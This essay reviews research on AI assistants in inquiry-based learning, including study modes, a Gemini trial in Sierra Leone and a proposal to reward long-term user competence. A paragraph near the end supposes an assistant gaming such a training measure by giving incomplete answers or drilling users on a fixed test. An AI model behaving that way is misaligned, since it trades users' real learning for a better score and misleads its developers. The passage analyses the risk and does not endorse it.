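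Of the 14 comparisons between teaching with and without AI, 13 favored AI, but Yahya and colleagues did not appraise the quality of the studies, and they warn against reading the results as evidence that AI works. Only three of the 66 studies assigned students at random. In seven of the 14 comparisons, the control group had conventional lessons, so its students had neither the inquiry nor the AI. Inquiry itself can make a large difference, as in Gousopoulos's results, where inquiry with printed questions beat ordinary teaching by more than the AI beat the printed questions. Researchers also tend to publish successes, and students may work harder with a new tool for a few weeks.

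Comparisons of one AI design with another avoid some of these problems. Five favored the design being tested, and five had mixed results. In one, engineering students did better with InquiryGPT, which withheld direct answers, than with ordinary ChatGPT. In another, an agent that followed the stages of inquiry did no better than a conventional one. Only eight of the 66 studies measured inquiry skills, and four of those had a comparison group. Most of the rest asked students what they thought of the tool or tested what they knew.

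### Why people prefer the answer

Designs that make people think tend to be unpopular. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021), 199 people decided how to make meals healthier, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it, obstacles the researchers call cognitive forcing. People who faced these obstacles were less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, who presumably need the help more.

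Students in Li, Liu and Ye's trial rated the guided version of ChatGPT as more useful for learning, yet they used the standard version 12.9% more often. Outside an experiment, a student can close the guided version and paste the problem into an ordinary chat. If the guided version adds 9.2 points relative to a search engine and the standard one subtracts 4.2, about 69% of students would have to switch before the average advantage disappeared. This assumes that switchers would gain and lose as much as everyone else. But the students who switch are more likely to be those who would otherwise have copied answers, so the advantage could disappear with fewer switchers.

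Sometimes people are also right to want only the answer. If passengers are stuck in the elevator, the owner needs the emergency number, not a question about waiting. Borah and colleagues showed 50 people real messages to assistants, each with a direct answer, a routine question and a question meant to provoke thought. People mostly preferred the direct answer, but they more often chose the thought-provoking question as the one that would make them curious. They were most open to questions when the message was about a dilemma, a creative project or how to frame research, and least open when someone wanted an explanation.

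The researchers then counted a thought-provoking question as useful if most of the people judging it agreed that it would make them curious, that a follow-up was appropriate and that it wasn't a burden. Of 93 questions, 18 clearly passed, 39 clearly failed and 36 were ambiguous. They deliberately included cases where an answer might be enough, so the share that passed would be different in everyday use. Still, an assistant that questioned every request would often annoy people, and many would stop using it.

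A sensible compromise would be to answer routine requests directly and ask questions only when the problem looks ill-defined. The owner's request is a hard case because it reads like a routine technical question. Only someone who suspects that speed isn't the real problem would treat it as ill-defined. The assistant could also answer and then add one question, for instance by listing the motors and asking what the tenants actually say. This doesn't delay the answer, but the owner may not read past the eight proposals to reach the question.

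### Study modes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have left this choice to users by adding separate learning modes. ChatGPT's Study Mode gives students guiding questions based on their aims and level. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* quotes OpenAI's promise that students will "learn something—not just finish something". Google's Gemini has a mode called Guided Learning. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025) describes it as offering guided questions, step-by-step support and feedback rather than direct answers. Anthropic introduced a similar mode for Claude in 2025.

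Guided Learning has had the most substantial test, though its maker, Google, helped run it. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) reports a preregistered randomized trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Google and its partner Fab AI asked teachers to use Gemini in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks, a total of about 12 hours. The 12 schools were in Port Loko District (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*).

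Students in classes offered Guided Learning progressed 0.258 standard deviations more in mathematics (p = 0.029). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. The estimate includes the 31% of students who didn't engage with the tool. If they gained nothing from it, the effect on the rest was about 0.37 standard deviations.

This is a good result for a school system with few resources, but the trial tested the effect of adding Guided Learning to lessons. It doesn't show whether ordinary Gemini would have done worse, which is the comparison needed to justify a separate mode. Teachers in the trial also decided when to use the tool, whereas a student alone at home can leave a study mode whenever she likes.

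There is much less independent evidence. Edutopia's try-out of Study Mode shows how the mode behaves, but it can't measure what students can do afterwards. None of this work measured whether students who use a study mode go on to ask more questions of their own. These modes mostly help with a subject that the student or teacher has already chosen, so they could succeed as tutors and still do little to help students find problems.

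Schools can also train students instead of changing the assistant. In an experiment by Bocconi University and OpenAI with more than 1,000 students, access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of work on a realistic assignment. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports that an exercise in causal reasoning had a separate effect that complemented ChatGPT's. If the effect of such training lasts, students can benefit from it with any assistant, including one that answers everything.

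### Training assistants on what users can do later

Developers commonly train assistants partly on people's ratings of individual replies, which favors replies that please people immediately. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers also aim for users' long-term competence. In its simplest form, the score for a reply would be

R = H + βU

Here, H is how helpful the user finds the reply, U is its effect on how well she later does without AI, and β is how much the developer cares about that effect. Suppose the list of motors has an H of 8 and a U of −2, while a question about the tenants has an H of 5 and a U of 2. If β is zero, the list scores higher, 8 to 5. The question scores higher once β exceeds 0.75, because 5 + 2β is then greater than 8 − 2β.

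U is hard to measure. The owner may have 300 conversations with her assistant before anyone tests her, and her result won't show which of them helped. Scoring whole versions of an assistant would be more practical. A developer could randomly give users one of two versions for several months and then give both groups the same unaided test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the developer would need about 3,100 people to complete the test, or about 12,600 for a difference of 0.05. A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage that if enough of them agreed to spend half an hour working without AI.

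Those who agree may not be typical, and a demanding assistant could appear to raise scores only because some users abandon it. Suppose half of the users are keen and would score 70 on the test, half are casual and would score 50, and neither version of the assistant affects their scores. If everyone keeps using the version that gives answers, its users average 60. If half of the casual users abandon the version that asks questions, its remaining users average about 63. The developer would also have to test the people who left, and they are the least likely to cooperate.

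Comparing two versions of an assistant also can't show whether both do harm. That requires a third group without AI, and few people would give up their assistants for months. Schools might be the best place to run such a study, since teachers already give tests and decide which tools students use.

Any measure can also go wrong once developers train on it. If U were the number of questions people ask, an assistant could raise it by giving incomplete answers. If U were a fixed test of framing, the assistant could drill people in that test. Developers might turn to quicker substitutes, such as having a language model judge how curious users seem in their next message, but Borah and colleagues' conflicting results show that these can be unreliable. They also warn against using their work to make conversations longer. A company that profits from attention could easily mistake longer conversations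 for greater curiosity.

A better test would avoid telling people what to look for. For instance, researchers could give people a building manager's monthly report in which complaints rise every Monday, ask them to summarize it, and see who remarks on the pattern. They would need many reports with different oddities, so that no assistant could prepare its users for a particular one. Whether someone notices a single oddity is also weak evidence about that person, so each participant would have to read several reports, which would make the test longer and volunteers harder to find.

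Finally, somebody has to decide which abilities are worth keeping. The owner may want to stay good at understanding her tenants but have no interest in learning about motors. If a developer used the same β for every subject, the assistant would either waste her time on motors or do too little to maintain her understanding of her tenants. She could set β for each subject herself, but she would have to know which skills she was at risk of losing.
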